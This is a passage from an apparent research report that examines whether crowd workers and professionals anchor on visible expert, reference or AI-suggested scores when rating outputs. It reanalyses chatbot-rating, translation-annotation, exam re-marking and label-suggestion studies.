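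If anchors work by stretching the scale, other numbers on the same scale should soon undo the effect. *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports a test in which people saw an anchor, answered twelve questions about other values on the scale, and then estimated the attribute the anchor belonged to. The anchors still had their effect, and the last number people considered before estimating made little difference. This result is hard to reconcile with scale distortion, at least for estimates of objects. Severity ratings may be easier to distort, because the point at which a 3 becomes a 4 on a harm scale is much vaguer than the length of a metre.

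The remaining explanation is that people treat the number as advice. They would then move further for a clinician than for a novice, and not at all for a wheel. It can't be the whole story, because Steve's raters moved for a wheel. Strack and Mussweiler also found that students' estimates shifted after absurd anchors, such as a length of 45,000 km for the river Elbe, which nobody could have mistaken for a useful tip. But advice may still account for most of the movement when the number really does come from a clinician. (It may account for some of it in the river study too, where the hints were true.)

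No single account fits all of these results. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* argues for combining two of them, and which process dominates may well depend on the task. Even the direction of the effect can change. Röseler and colleagues had people estimate distances between cities by clicking on a line with the anchor marked on it. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the estimates by about 56 km, and the researchers aren't sure why. So when an evaluator marks a clinician's score on a slider, workers' ratings may not move towards it.

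### How far a worker should move

Under simple assumptions, it is possible to calculate how far a worker should move towards a clinician's score. Suppose that each answer has a true severity, and that the worker's unaided score and the clinician's score both equal it plus some error. The errors average zero, so neither person is consistently harsh or lenient, and they are independent, so the worker's mistakes are unrelated to the clinician's. The worker's final rating is a blend that gives the clinician's score a weight of w:

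final rating = (1 − w) × own score + w × clinician's score

The average squared error of this blend is

(1 − w)² × rater error variance + w² × expert error variance

A larger w reduces the first term, because less of the worker's own error gets into the rating, but it lets in more of the clinician's. The total is smallest where the two effects balance. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

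w* = rater error variance / (rater error variance + expert error variance)

If the worker and the clinician are equally error-prone, the worker should go halfway. If the worker is typically off by one point and the clinician by half a point, the variances are 1 and 0.25, and w* is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. A worker who starts at 2 and sees a 4 should then move to 3.6, or 4 on a whole-number scale. The average squared error would be 1 for workers who ignored the clinician, 0.31 for those who went halfway, 0.25 for those who copied the clinician and 0.20 for those who used the best weight. In this example, the worker who entered a 3 moved too little, even though the rating looked anchored.

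Now suppose the clinician is typically off by two points, so the error variance is 4. The best weight drops to 0.2, the worker should stay at about 2.4, and the same rating of 3 is too high. This case is plausible, given how little the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed about severity. Showing the average of three clinicians' scores would help if their errors were independent, because it would cut the variance from 4 to 1.33 and raise the best weight to 0.43.

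Real workers won't fit these assumptions exactly. If they tend to be too lenient, as Kumar and colleagues' comparison of crowd workers with experts suggests they might be, they should lean further towards an unbiased clinician than the formula implies. If a worker and a clinician both misjudge an answer because it is fluent, their errors aren't independent, so combining their scores removes less error than it appears to. The assumption that a true severity exists may also be wrong. When a worker and a clinician disagree about values, neither is making an error, so the formula doesn't apply.

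An evaluator can estimate the experts' error variance by comparing clinicians' independent scores of the same answers, though this misses any mistake they all share. Workers who see only a single score, such as a 4, can't do this, so they have to guess how reliable the clinician is, and a reasonable guess may still be wrong.

### When following the number is not a bias

So a pull of 0.5 could be too much, too little or exactly right. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes much the same objection to two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, in which crowd workers used an AI model's recommendations to help predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and picked training examples that matched that figure. In the test part of the first experiment, the model was right only 58% of the time, because the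 researchers had reversed eight of its 36 predictions. The researchers counted it as anchoring bias when workers followed the wrong recommendations.

Collins thinks the workers were simply using what they had been told. To call their behaviour biased, the researchers would need a model of what a sensible person would do with a recommendation that appeared to be 85% accurate, and such a person would mostly follow it. In the second experiment, workers who saw recommendations did worse than unaided workers when the model was wrong, but better when it was right. They could have avoided all of the harm only by ignoring the model completely, which would also have lost them the benefit.

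He goes further and argues that people usually anchor too little on good advice. Part of his evidence is his reanalysis of data from Dietvorst and colleagues, in which one group of people who could change some of a statistical model's forecasts made them less accurate. His argument may not carry over to severity scores, because a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, while there may be no better check on a clinician's score of 4 than another clinician's opinion.

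Collins's objection to the label is convincing, but it doesn't rule out anchoring bias in general. He accepts that if an irrelevant anchor affects someone's answer at all, they haven't adjusted enough. A number that people know is random therefore gives a clean test of bias, because they should give it no weight. But the test can't show how much of the movement towards a clinician's score is bias, because people may treat a number differently when they have a reason to trust it.

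To measure how a displayed score affects a rating, the experimenter needs to change the score without changing the answer being rated. If workers see real clinicians' scores and agree with them, that doesn't show the scores influenced them, because the clinician and the worker read the same answer. If it recommends a lethal dose, both will probably give it a 5, whether or not the worker has seen the clinician's score.

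One way to measure the pull of a displayed score is to shift real scores at random. Suppose a clinician gave an answer a 3. The experimenter tells a random half of the workers that the clinician gave it a 4, and tells the rest that the clinician gave it a 2. If the two groups' average ratings are 3.1 and 2.3, the pull is the 0.8-point difference between them divided by the 2-point difference in displayed scores, or 0.4. The experimenter can then compare the pull with w*, the weight workers should give the clinician's score. If w* is 0.8, workers are using the clinician's score too little, and if it is 0.2, they are deferring to it too much.

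Shifting scores deceives the workers, which Collins dislikes, partly because people who expect to be misled may stop trusting what experimenters tell them. By his reasoning, a worker who follows a shifted score isn't being irrational, since they had no way to know about the shift. But even if workers are being reasonable, an evaluator needs to know how much an expert's error changes their ratings. With a pull of 0.4, a clinician who scores an answer two points too high will raise the average worker's rating of it by 0.8 points.

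## A scored reference response shown beside the output

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, had crowd workers rate chatbots' replies and showed some of them another reply with a score of 100 beside it. Of the published experiments on non-experts rating AI outputs, this is probably the closest to the case of the worker and the clinician's 4, because it randomly assigned who saw a score. However, the score came from the researchers rather than an expert, was for quality rather than harm, and belonged to a different reply from the ones being rated.

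### Where the 100 came from

The 100 is part of a rating method called magnitude estimation. The worker gets a reference text with a score and rates other texts in proportion to it. If the reference scores 100, a text that seems twice as good gets 200 and one that seems half as good gets 50. The scale has no fixed ends, so workers can always make a finer distinction, and it avoids a problem with six-point scales, where some people avoid the highest and lowest scores.

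Novikova, Dusek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, compared this method with a six-point scale. They took 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, and three crowd workers rated each output for naturalness, informativeness and overall quality. They also tried a rank-based version of magnitude estimation, in which workers score the systems' outputs against one another as well as against the reference. Workers gave all three ratings in a single task in one setup and in separate tasks in the other. The table gives the ICC for the single task first and for separate tasks second.

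| Question | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | Rank-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.07, 0.12 | −0.03, 0.27 | 0.11, 0.42 |
| Quality | 0.02, 0.41 | 0.22, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.93, 0.78 | 0.59, 0.79 | 0.72, 0.82 |

With separate tasks, the rank-based version had the highest ICC on every question. *RankME* attributes this to the continuous scale and the direct comparisons between outputs. Crowd workers soon used the method on a larger scale, rating 20 systems and a baseline in a contest described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019).

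Santhanam and colleagues suspected that the workers agreed more for another reason. Magnitude estimation shows every worker the same number, 100, and they may all have anchored on it.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited 77 workers through Mechanical Turk. Each worker read 50 short exchanges from Reddit and rated three chatbots' attempts at the next reply. The two questions covered readability (whether the reply was fluent, grammatical and easy to understand) and coherence (whether it was relevant to the topic and context). Everyone used an open-ended scale.

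For 41 of the workers, the screen also showed a "standard response", the reply from the original Reddit conversation, with a value of 100 for both readability and coherence. The other 36 saw neither the reply nor the number. In each group, about half the workers answered both questions on one screen, and the rest answered them on successive screens.

The chatbots were small neural networks that the researchers had trained from scratch on Reddit conversations. They long predate today's models, and such systems were known for dull, generic replies.

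Workers who saw the reference gave higher ratings. Santhanam and colleagues didn't calculate a pull, so the last column below applies the between-group formula to their published means. For the first row, the pull is (72.94 − 58.92) / (100 − 58.92), or 0.34.

| Questions | Mean without reference | Mean with reference | Pull towards 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 58.92 | 72.94 | 0.34 |
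| Readability only, both on one screen | 64.97 | 83.13 | 0.52 |
| Coherence only, both on one screen | 52.89 | 62.74 | 0.21 |
| One at a time | 61.25 | 69.02 | 0.20 |

If the figures are taken at face value, workers' scores moved a third of the way to 100 when they answered both questions together and a fifth of the way when they answered them separately. Santhanam and colleagues call this anchoring and suggest that asking the questions separately may reduce it.

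### What the 100 told the workers

On an open-ended scale, though, the reference also sets the unit. If the researchers had valued the Reddit reply at 10, a worker who thought a chatbot's reply half as good should have entered 5, and that would not be a bias towards 10. Workers without a reference had to choose their own unit. Their averages of about 60 suggest that many rated out of 100, but some may have rated out of 10, which would lower the group's average. The reference would then seem to raise ratings when it had only put everyone on the same scale, which this report defines as calibration.

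The larger pull on readability ratings is ambiguous too. A short, generic reply can be about as readable as a human's even when it has little to do with the conversation, so a worker who compared the two carefully might rate it near 100 for readability and much lower for coherence. The experiment has no independent standard for either quality, so it can't show whether the reference made ratings more accurate or less.

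Because the reference score was always 100, we can't tell from the ratings how a lower score would have affected them. Lewinson and Katz could compare an 8 with a 2, but here the only comparison is between a scored reference and no reference.

### The slowest workers

Santhanam and colleagues also divided the workers by whether they took more or less than the average time of 57 minutes, and they report the biggest effects among the slower ones. But two of their tables give different counts for the group that answered both questions together without a reference. The table of mean ratings lists 7 faster and 11 slower workers, while the table of ICCs lists 11 faster and 7 slower.

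We can tell which is right from the published means, because the faster and slower workers' averages must combine to give the whole group's average. In the table below, the numbers in brackets are for faster workers first, then slower ones.

| Group | Faster workers' mean | Slower workers' mean | Combined, sizes from the table of means | Combined, sizes from the table of ICCs | Reported overall mean |
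|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, no reference | 71.19 | 39.65 | 51.92 (7, 11) | 58.92 (11, 7) | 58.92 |
| Together, reference | 73.53 | 72.35 | 72.94 (11, 11) | 72.94 (11, 11) | 72.94 |
| Separately, no reference | 61.96 | 58.75 | 59.46 (4, 14) | 61.25 (14, 4) | 61.25 |
| Separately, reference | 64.02 | 83.00 | 78.01 (5, 14) | 69.01 (14, 5) | 69.02 |

The group sizes in the table of ICCs reproduce the reported means almost exactly, so the table of means evidently swaps the faster and slower groups. This means the slower groups had only 7, 11, 4 and 5 people. Santhanam and colleagues warn that two of their groups are small, but they apply the warning to the faster workers.

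Almost all of the reference's overall effect comes from the 27 slower workers. Among the 50 faster workers, the reference raised the average by only 2.3 points (a pull of 0.08) when the questions came together and 2.1 points (a pull of 0.05) when they came separately. With the questions together, the overall effect comes mostly from seven slow workers who had no reference and averaged 39.65. With the questions separate, it comes mostly from five slow workers who had a reference and averaged 83.

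A few people rating on a different scale could produce a figure like 39.65. If three of the seven had rated out of 10 and averaged 6, and the other four had averaged 65, the group's mean would be 39.7. This is a guess, but someone could check it against the anonymised data the researchers have posted.

Slow workers may also really be more open to influence, perhaps because they spend longer comparing each reply with the reference. The split by time can't establish this, because workers who saw the reference took longer on average (66 minutes against 55 with the questions together). The reference may therefore have changed who counted as slow, and the slow workers with and without it are no longer randomly formed groups.

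The result for experience has a similar weakness, because it compares four people with five. With both questions on one screen, workers who had evaluated chatbots' replies before averaged 74.41 with a reference and 38.36 without. Santhanam and colleagues take this as a sign that experience makes people more susceptible to anchoring, but they note that the pattern reversed when the questions came separately.

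### Agreement between the workers

The reference raised agreement in three of the four comparisons.

| Questions | ICC without reference | ICC with reference | Estimate for one worker, without | Estimate for one worker, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, together | 0.74 | 0.921 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Coherence, together | 0.76 | 0.855 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Readability, separately | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
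| Coherence, separately | 0.151 | 0.727 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The last two columns are not in the paper. They are there because the published ICCs seem to describe the average rating of a whole group, which is much steadier than one person's. The subgroups give this away. With a reference and both questions together, the ICC for readability was 0.86 among the 11 faster workers and 0.83 among the 11 slower ones, yet it was 0.921 for all 22. Pooling two groups would not normally make individual workers more consistent than they were in either group, but an average of 22 people is steadier than an average of 11. For a group of k workers, the standard conversion back to a single worker is

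ICC for one worker = group ICC / (k − (k − 1) × group ICC)

Even with a reference on the screen, differences between the replies accounted for only about a third of the variation in individual workers' readability ratings and a fifth or less of the variation in their coherence ratings.

The largest improvement, from 0.151 to 0.727 for coherence, also depends on a few people. In that no-reference group, the 11 workers who had never evaluated chatbots had an ICC of 0.46. The seven who had evaluated them had an ICC of −0.88, meaning their ratings conflicted so much that the average carried no usable information.

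It isn't clear why agreement rose in the other two comparisons. A constant reference score of 100 doesn't necessarily raise the ICC, because it can shift the ratings of good and bad replies alike. A shared unit might raise it, on the versions of the ICC that penalise constant gaps between workers. Alternatively, the Reddit reply may have helped workers follow the conversation and so agree on which replies made sense.

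### Separating the text from the number

Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the reply or its score caused the effect. They planned another experiment to find out, but don't seem to have published it. Santhanam's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Towards Adapting Cognitive Architectures for Knowledgeable & Personalized Dialogue Systems*, repeats the 2020 results and leaves a closer study of anchoring for later.

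Research on translation suggests that the reference text may affect ratings apart from its score. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) raises the concern that raters who see a reference translation may mark down another good translation just for being different. According to *REBEAL* (2026), Ma and colleagues found in 2017 that raters who saw poor references were more biased and agreed less. However, the chatbots' ratings went up, so if the Reddit reply made their replies look worse by comparison, its score must have raised the ratings by more than the reply lowered them.

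An earlier experiment, reported in Santhanam and Shaikh's *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019), came closer to varying the reference score. Four groups of 40 crowd workers rated the same kind of chatbot replies in different ways. One group used a six-point scale and another ranked the replies from best to worst. The other two used magnitude estimation, which meant scoring replies relative to a reference. The reference score was always 100 for one of these groups, while for the other it was based on automatic measures of readability and coherence and so changed from one conversation to the next.

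If the displayed number pulls ratings towards it, the last group should have rated replies higher when the reference had a higher value. Santhanam and Shaikh didn't report whether this happened. Even if it did, the workers might only have been following the instruction to score in proportion.

The researchers found that readability and coherence ratings correlated strongly with each other when raters saw a scored reference (0.79 when its score was fixed and 0.77 when it changed), but hardly at all on the six-point scale (0.1). They suspected anchoring. Agreement between raters was also higher with a scored reference than on the six-point scale.

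Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues (2022), in *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output*, repeated this experiment with 163 new participants and the same chatbot replies, but did not reproduce either of those findings.

| Result | Six-point scale | Reference at 100 | Reference value varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC for readability, 2019 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| ICC for readability, 2022 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
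| ICC for coherence, 2019 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| ICC for coherence, 2022 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Correlation between the two questions, 2019 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Correlation between the two questions, 2022 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The correlations may differ because the two teams processed the data differently. Braggaar and colleagues think the original researchers converted some raw scores into ranks, but they couldn't reproduce that step, so they used the raw scores. Still, the replication gives little reason to expect that a scored reference will make raters agree more than an ordinary six-point scale does.

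In both studies, workers with no experience of rating chatbots had higher ICCs than workers who had done it before, but this is probably an artefact of group size. These ICCs also seem to describe group averages, which tend to be more reliable with more raters, and the inexperienced groups were nearly always larger. In the 2022 study, the ICC for readability on the six-point scale was 0.88 for 32 inexperienced people and 0.74 for 10 experienced ones (on the version that ignores constant gaps between raters). Converted to single raters, the figures are about 0.19 and 0.22, so the inexperienced group's advantage disappears.

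Neither study had a group that used the open-ended scale without a reference, so neither tests the 2020 result directly. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 experiment. A repeat with current models would need a different measure of quality, because their replies are so fluent that most workers would presumably rate their readability close to a human's even without a reference. Showing a reference scored 100 could then shift those ratings only slightly.

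A better test would use a closed scale with a descriptor for every grade, so that the reference score no longer defines the scale's unit. Two groups of workers could rate medical answers for harm from 1 to 5 beside the same reference answer, shown with a clinician's grade of 2 to one group and 4 to the other. A third group could see the reference answer without a grade, and a fourth could see no reference. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the grade, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of the reference text. A high reference grade could reasonably move ratings in either direction. Workers who see that a fairly harmless-looking answer earned a 4 may decide that the scale is strict and grade everything higher, or may decide that the answer they are rating is milder than a 4 and grade it lower.

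*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that AI judges, language models that grade other models' outputs, changed their scores markedly when given information about earlier attempts, including a previous score. The standardised difference was up to 0.71. Within the range of low scores tested, the value of the previous score made comparatively little further difference. People may well respond more to the value, as they did in Lewinson and Katz's wheel experiment, but the result is a reason not to assume that raters who change their ratings after seeing a score are responding to its value.

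*A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) gives AI judges a reference answer that is always scored 8. In one check, the judge scores a second answer that the same model wrote to the same question. If the model's answers are consistently good, an accurate judge should give the second one about an 8 too. An evaluator could check crowd workers the same way by adding similar pairs to their batches. A worker who copied every reference score would pass, however, so the batches would also need answers that are clearly worse than the reference.

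## Severity marks already on the output

In the opening case, the clinician's 4 is on the answer the worker has to rate, not on a reference beside it. No published experiment seems to have tested this by comparing ratings from non-experts who saw specialists' severity marks on the AI outputs they were rating with ratings from non-experts who saw no marks.

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students labelled posts with the help of suggested labels, at least some of them from a model trained on experts' labels. Agreement and accuracy were higher among students who got suggestions. This is only indirect evidence, because the posts were not AI outputs and the labels were categories of opinion, not grades of severity. The best evidence on severity marks comes from professional translators who edited existing marks on machine translations,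 and the best evidence on visible scores comes from school exams.

### Editing existing marks

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, gave professional translators news translations that already carried MQM error marks. The severities of these marks largely determine a translation's score. The translators could delete a mark, change its extent, category or severity, or add new ones. The existing marks came from the translator doing the review, a colleague or one of two automatic systems, and the researchers didn't tell the translators which.

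Three translators had already rated each document from scratch. In the second round, one of them edited their own marks, and the other two edited each other's. Two of the three also edited an automatic system's marks. These roles were assigned at random for each document. Eight translators worked on Chinese-English and ten on English-German.

| Language pair | Source of the marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
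|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English | Same translator | 81.3% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 30.1% |
| Chinese-English | Colleague | 61.9% | 12.8% | 25.3% | 59.2% |
| Chinese-English | Automatic system | 48.0% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 173.8% |
| English-German | Same translator | 83.4% | 6.4% | 10.2% | 41.0% |
| English-German | Colleague | 67.3% | 11.7% | 20.9% | 54.6% |
| English-German | Automatic system | 47.5% | 27.6% | 24.9% | 202.1% |

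(All figures are percentages of the existing marks, so additions can exceed 100%.)

The translators kept most of their own marks, fewer of a colleague's and about half of a machine's. Nobody told them the source, so they can't have been judging the marks by the source's reputation, though they may have recognised their own work. They also found errors they had missed the first time, even when editing their own marks.

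A translator may keep a colleague's mark because he agrees with it, so the 61.9% doesn't directly measure dependence on the colleague. The overlap between the marks of translators who work independently gives a rough comparison. Riley and colleagues measured this overlap character by character, with half credit where two translators marked the same text but chose different severities. Independent marks scored only 0.31 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score also falls when one translator misses an error that the other marked, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of marks kept. Still, Ben probably kept many of Cem's marks in places that Ben had left unmarked on his first reading. Some of these marks would be on real errors that he had overlooked, and he may have let others stand because they weren't obviously wrong.

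He would also have had good reason to reject some of them, because professionals' marks are noisy. In *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024), pairs of experts marked errors in the same translations after two rounds of training and feedback. Their agreement on whole segments averaged a kappa of only 0.32, ranging from 0.23 to 0.54 across eight tasks.

Starting from the automatic systems' short lists of marks doesn't seem to have made the translators stop looking for errors. Working from scratch, they had found 2.7 times as many errors as the systems. After editing the systems' marks, they ended up with about 2.5 marks for every original one in Chinese-English and 2.8 in English-German, so they found roughly as many errors as they had without help.

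The study is less informative about severity itself because its "changed" column combines new severities with new categories and boundaries. We can't tell how often a translator accepted that something was an error but downgraded it from major to minor.

### False marks planted among real ones

To test for over-reliance, Riley and colleagues planted false errors in one document per language pair. In each segment of each translation, they chose one or two words (strictly, tokens) at random from text that none of the three translators had marked, and labelled them as a major error with a random category. To make the false marks less conspicuous, they mixed them with those of the translator who had found the most errors in that document.

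Translators kept 12.8% of these on average in Chinese-English and 24.8% in English-German, though the researchers had expected them to keep almost none. They changed another 4.9% and 4.4%, respectively. The median shares kept were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few translators kept far more than the rest. One English-German translator kept 78.8%. If all ten English-German translators took part, the other nine kept 18.8% on average.

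These figures give a cleaner estimate of the pull than the shares of real marks, because the researchers chose the words at random. A major error usually carries a 5-point deduction, and a translator working alone would presumably have deducted nothing for these words. Keeping 12.8% of the false marks therefore adds an average of 0.64 points per mark to the deduction, a pull of about 0.13. For English-German the pull is about 0.25. Both would be slightly higher if some of the changed marks still carried points. For the translator who kept 78.8%, each false mark added almost 4 points on average.

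A few of the planted marks may have landed on real errors that all three translators had missed, which would make the translators look more gullible than they were. But random marks are unusually easy to reject. Translators would probably accept more of an expert's mistakes, which are more likely to flag something that could plausibly be an error or to grade a real flaw too harshly.

### Whether the edited marks are better

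If Ben edits Cem's marks, the result will resemble Cem's, so their agreement isn't evidence of quality. Riley and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing Ben's edited version with Ana's marks. Ana hadn't seen Ben's or Cem's marks, and they hadn't seen hers, so copying can't have brought the two sets closer together.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which the two sets of marks agreed on whether one translation of a segment was better than, worse than or as good as another.

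| Marks compared | English-German | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's first marks, Ben's first marks | 0.572 | 0.526 |
| Ana's marks after editing her own, Ben's first marks | 0.590 | 0.534 |
| Ana's first marks, Ben's edit of Cem's | 0.613 | 0.549 |
| Ana's marks after editing her own, Ben's edit of Cem's | 0.659 | 0.566 |

Agreement rose at each step, and so did the overlap between marked characters. The most likely explanation is that editing removed some mistakes and caught some missed errors, which brought both sides closer to the actual errors in the translations. This is good evidence that quality improved, but several other explanations remain possible.

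The translators may have converged on a shared professional habit, such as penalising a phrasing that readers wouldn't mind. The measure also uses only rankings, which wouldn't have changed if editing had made every score harsher by the same amount. That sort of shift matters a great deal when the score is meant to measure how bad something is.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from seeing someone else's marks. Ben had already rated the translation once, so his edit of Cem's marks benefited from a second reading as well as from Cem's opinion. The study has no group that rated everything twice from scratch. It also doesn't compare Ben's edit with a simple average of his and Cem's independent scores. That average would take the same number of ratings and would probably also agree with Ana's scores better than either score alone.

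The same problem affects the finding that editing a machine's marks improved on rating from scratch, since those translators had also read the translations before. A grammar annotation experiment suggests that the extra reading matters. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) describes earlier work by Marcus and colleagues, in which people who corrected a program's output agreed more and produced better work than people who started from scratch. But when the 2016 experiment added a review of the human-made annotations, the ones that had started from a program's output were worse.

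### Exam scripts with the first mark showing

Exam boards often have a second examiner check the first one's marks, so they have long had to decide whether to hide the original marks from the second examiner. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark the same 200 scripts, 100 with the original marks and comments still on them and 100 without. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, reports in *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) that the new marks correlated with the original ones at 0.94 when the examiners could see the originals and 0.87 when they couldn't.

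Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, made a similar comparison with 200 scripts in each of two GCSE subjects (English pupils usually take GCSEs at 16). In each subject, two senior examiners re-marked all the scripts. Each saw the original marks on a different half, so every script was re-marked once with those marks visible and once without. Assistant examiners also re-marked all the scripts blind.

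These results allow a rough estimate of the pull, w, which is how far an examiner moves from their own mark toward the original, as a share of the gap between them. A share of 1 − w of the gap remains, so w is about 1 minus the ratio of the average gap with marks visible to the average gap with marks hidden.

| Exam | Average gap, marks hidden | Average gap, marks visible | Approximate pull |
|---|---|---|---|
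| Unnamed subject, 1979 | 5.51 | 2.74 | 0.50 |
| Classical Greek, 2007 (out of 60) | 1.97 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| English, 2007 (out of 40) | 5.64 | 1.84 | 0.67 |

A second estimate of the pull for English comes from the average marks. The two senior examiners were lenient when they worked blind, averaging 25.31 against the original average of 22.08. When they could see the original marks, they averaged 22.73. That is a pull of (25.31 − 22.73) / (25.31 − 22.08), or 0.80. They seem to have given up most of their general leniency while still disagreeing about particular scripts.

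*Examiners' annotations* cites Laming's suggestion that earlier marks influence examiners where the mark scheme leaves them unsure. English calls for more interpretation than Classical Greek, and seeing the original marks shrank the gap by more marks in English (3.8) than in Greek (1.3), but the proportional reduction was almost identical. With only two senior examiners per subject, this comparison is weak evidence for or against Laming's suggestion. The marks also came with comments, so the examiners may have been responding to the first examiner's reasons as well as to the number.

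In *Are Moderators Moderate?*, Garry, McCool and O'Neill found the same pattern in an experiment with politics exams. Moderators who saw the first marker's grade differed from it less than two independent markers differed from each other. The researchers suggest that independent marking is therefore more objective and reliable. But a moderator who agrees with a correct grade hasn't made a mistake, so showing which method is more accurate would require an outside standard.

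Vidal Rodeiro's data include one, because the assistants' blind marks are independent of the senior examiners' visible re-marks. In English, the assistants' marks correlated at 0.70 with the original marks, 0.68 with the senior examiners' blind marks and 0.74 with their visible re-marks. So the senior examiners agreed slightly more with the assistants when they could see the original marks. In Classical Greek, where everyone agreed closely anyway, the corresponding figures were 0.954, 0.948 and 0.955.

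Ofqual tested accuracy on a larger scale, with 32 senior examiners and 280 scripts from three exams. The researchers estimated each script's true score by averaging all the blind marks it received. Of the original marks, 74% were within two marks of this estimate. Having two examiners mark blind and then settle their differences worked best, raising the figure to 86%. Reviewing the script with the original marks visible came second, about 5 or 6 percentage points behind but ahead of a single blind re-mark.

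That last result is more impressive because each blind mark was included in the average used to estimate the true score. This gave blind marking an advantage, yet it still did worse. (The better method had the same advantage, because its examiners started from those blind marks.) However, the examiners had earlier reviewed some or all of the same scripts with the original marks showing. The researchers thought the examiners were unlikely to remember the marks among so many scripts. If the examiners did remember them, the estimated true scores would lean towards the original marks and make the visible reviews look more accurate than they were.

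A strong pull toward the first examiner's mark can make the second examiner more accurate even when it exceeds the best weight, which is 0.5 for two equally good examiners with independent errors. If each has an average squared error of 1 when working alone, a pull of 0.67 cuts the second examiner's error to 0.56, and a pull of 0.80 cuts it to 0.68.

None of this is a reason to show raters the first scores when the aim is to check those scores. Ofqual cites two studies in which senior examiners overestimated their assistants' accuracy when they could see the assistants' marks. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), eight clinicians rated 75 conversations with health chatbots to test an automated scoring system, and the interface hid the automated scores to prevent anchoring. But the researchers had first trained the clinicians with three rounds of practice ratings, and after each round they analysed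 where the clinicians and the automated system disagreed. If the clinicians saw those analyses, the system may have influenced them before the actual rating began.

### From professionals to crowd workers

All of these examiners and translators were professionals, and Riley and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to less experienced raters. The exam results show that skilled people move their marks a long way towards one they can see. The second examiners were senior, so they probably weren't deferring to someone of higher rank. A crowd worker who sees a clinician's score has much more reason to defer, so it would be surprising if the score had no effect. But the size of that effect could be very different, so the exam figures aren't a sensible estimate of it.

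The translators' ability to reject false marks is the result least likely to carry over to crowd workers. Ana reads both languages and can see that a randomly marked word is correct. A crowd worker who sees advice about a swollen calf marked "severe" may have no way to tell whether the clinician is right. The translators had also already rated the same translations, and the headache experiment by Riva and colleagues suggests that people who rate first are harder to influence. Crowd workers would usually see the marks on their first reading.

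*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) suggests that crowd workers may be particularly susceptible to suggestions from language models, but leaves open whether specialists are less susceptible. A reasonable guess is that they are. But crowd workers might still benefit more from visible marks than professionals do, because they have more to learn from the correct ones. Riley and colleagues likewise expect that using professionals left them less room for improvement. Whether the gain from correct marks would outweigh the harm from false ones depends on how often the experts are wrong and whether workers can tell.

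If workers can't tell which expert marks are wrong, their best policy may be to keep them all. Their ratings would then be as accurate as the expert's, but the evaluator would have paid them for nothing. Showing workers expert marks on the same item is worthwhile only if they add something, such as errors the expert missed.

Translation would be a good place to test this, because Kocmi and colleagues' simpler marking method drops the error categories, partly so that non-experts can use it. Researchers could change a random selection of professionals' minor marks to major, then have bilingual crowd workers edit the full set of marks while a control group rates the same translations without marks. Other professionals' marks, shown to neither group, could serve as the standard. *EduPanel* (2026) uses a similar design with experts, who scored teaching videos first on their own and then with AI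 scores in view, some of which the researchers had shifted by at least two points. In the instructions, the researchers told the experts to verify the scores and not copy them, but didn't mention that any were deliberately wrong.

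## Labels and scores supplied by AI

A language model can label thousands of items in an afternoon, far more than a clinician can. This has let researchers run larger experiments with AI labels than anyone seems to have attempted with experts' scores. In these experiments, some raters see the labels and others do not. The results are good evidence that seeing a judgement shifts non-experts' ratings, but weaker evidence of how far a clinician's score would shift them, because non-experts may trust a language model more or less than they trust a clinician.

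### Suggested labels for conversations

In the preregistered study *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations, labelling conversations rather than grading AI outputs. They read excerpts from group discussions, mostly New Yorkers talking about Covid and vaccines, and ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends.

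Some workers got no help. The others saw themes that a language model, usually GPT-4, had suggested for the excerpt, in one of three ways:

- a list under the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- the suggested themes already highlighted on the form.

Five workers labelled each of 200 excerpts. The table shows how many of GPT-4's suggested labels the workers also applied, with the range across the three displays.

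| Workers who had to apply the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The top row overstates how much individual workers were swayed, because a majority vote magnifies small shifts. If each worker's chance of applying a label rises from 45% to 65%, the chance that at least three of five apply it rises from 41% to 76%. The published figures allow only a rough estimate for individuals. On average, a worker applied between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them and between 65% and 78% after seeing them, which is a pull of between 0.24 and 0.68.

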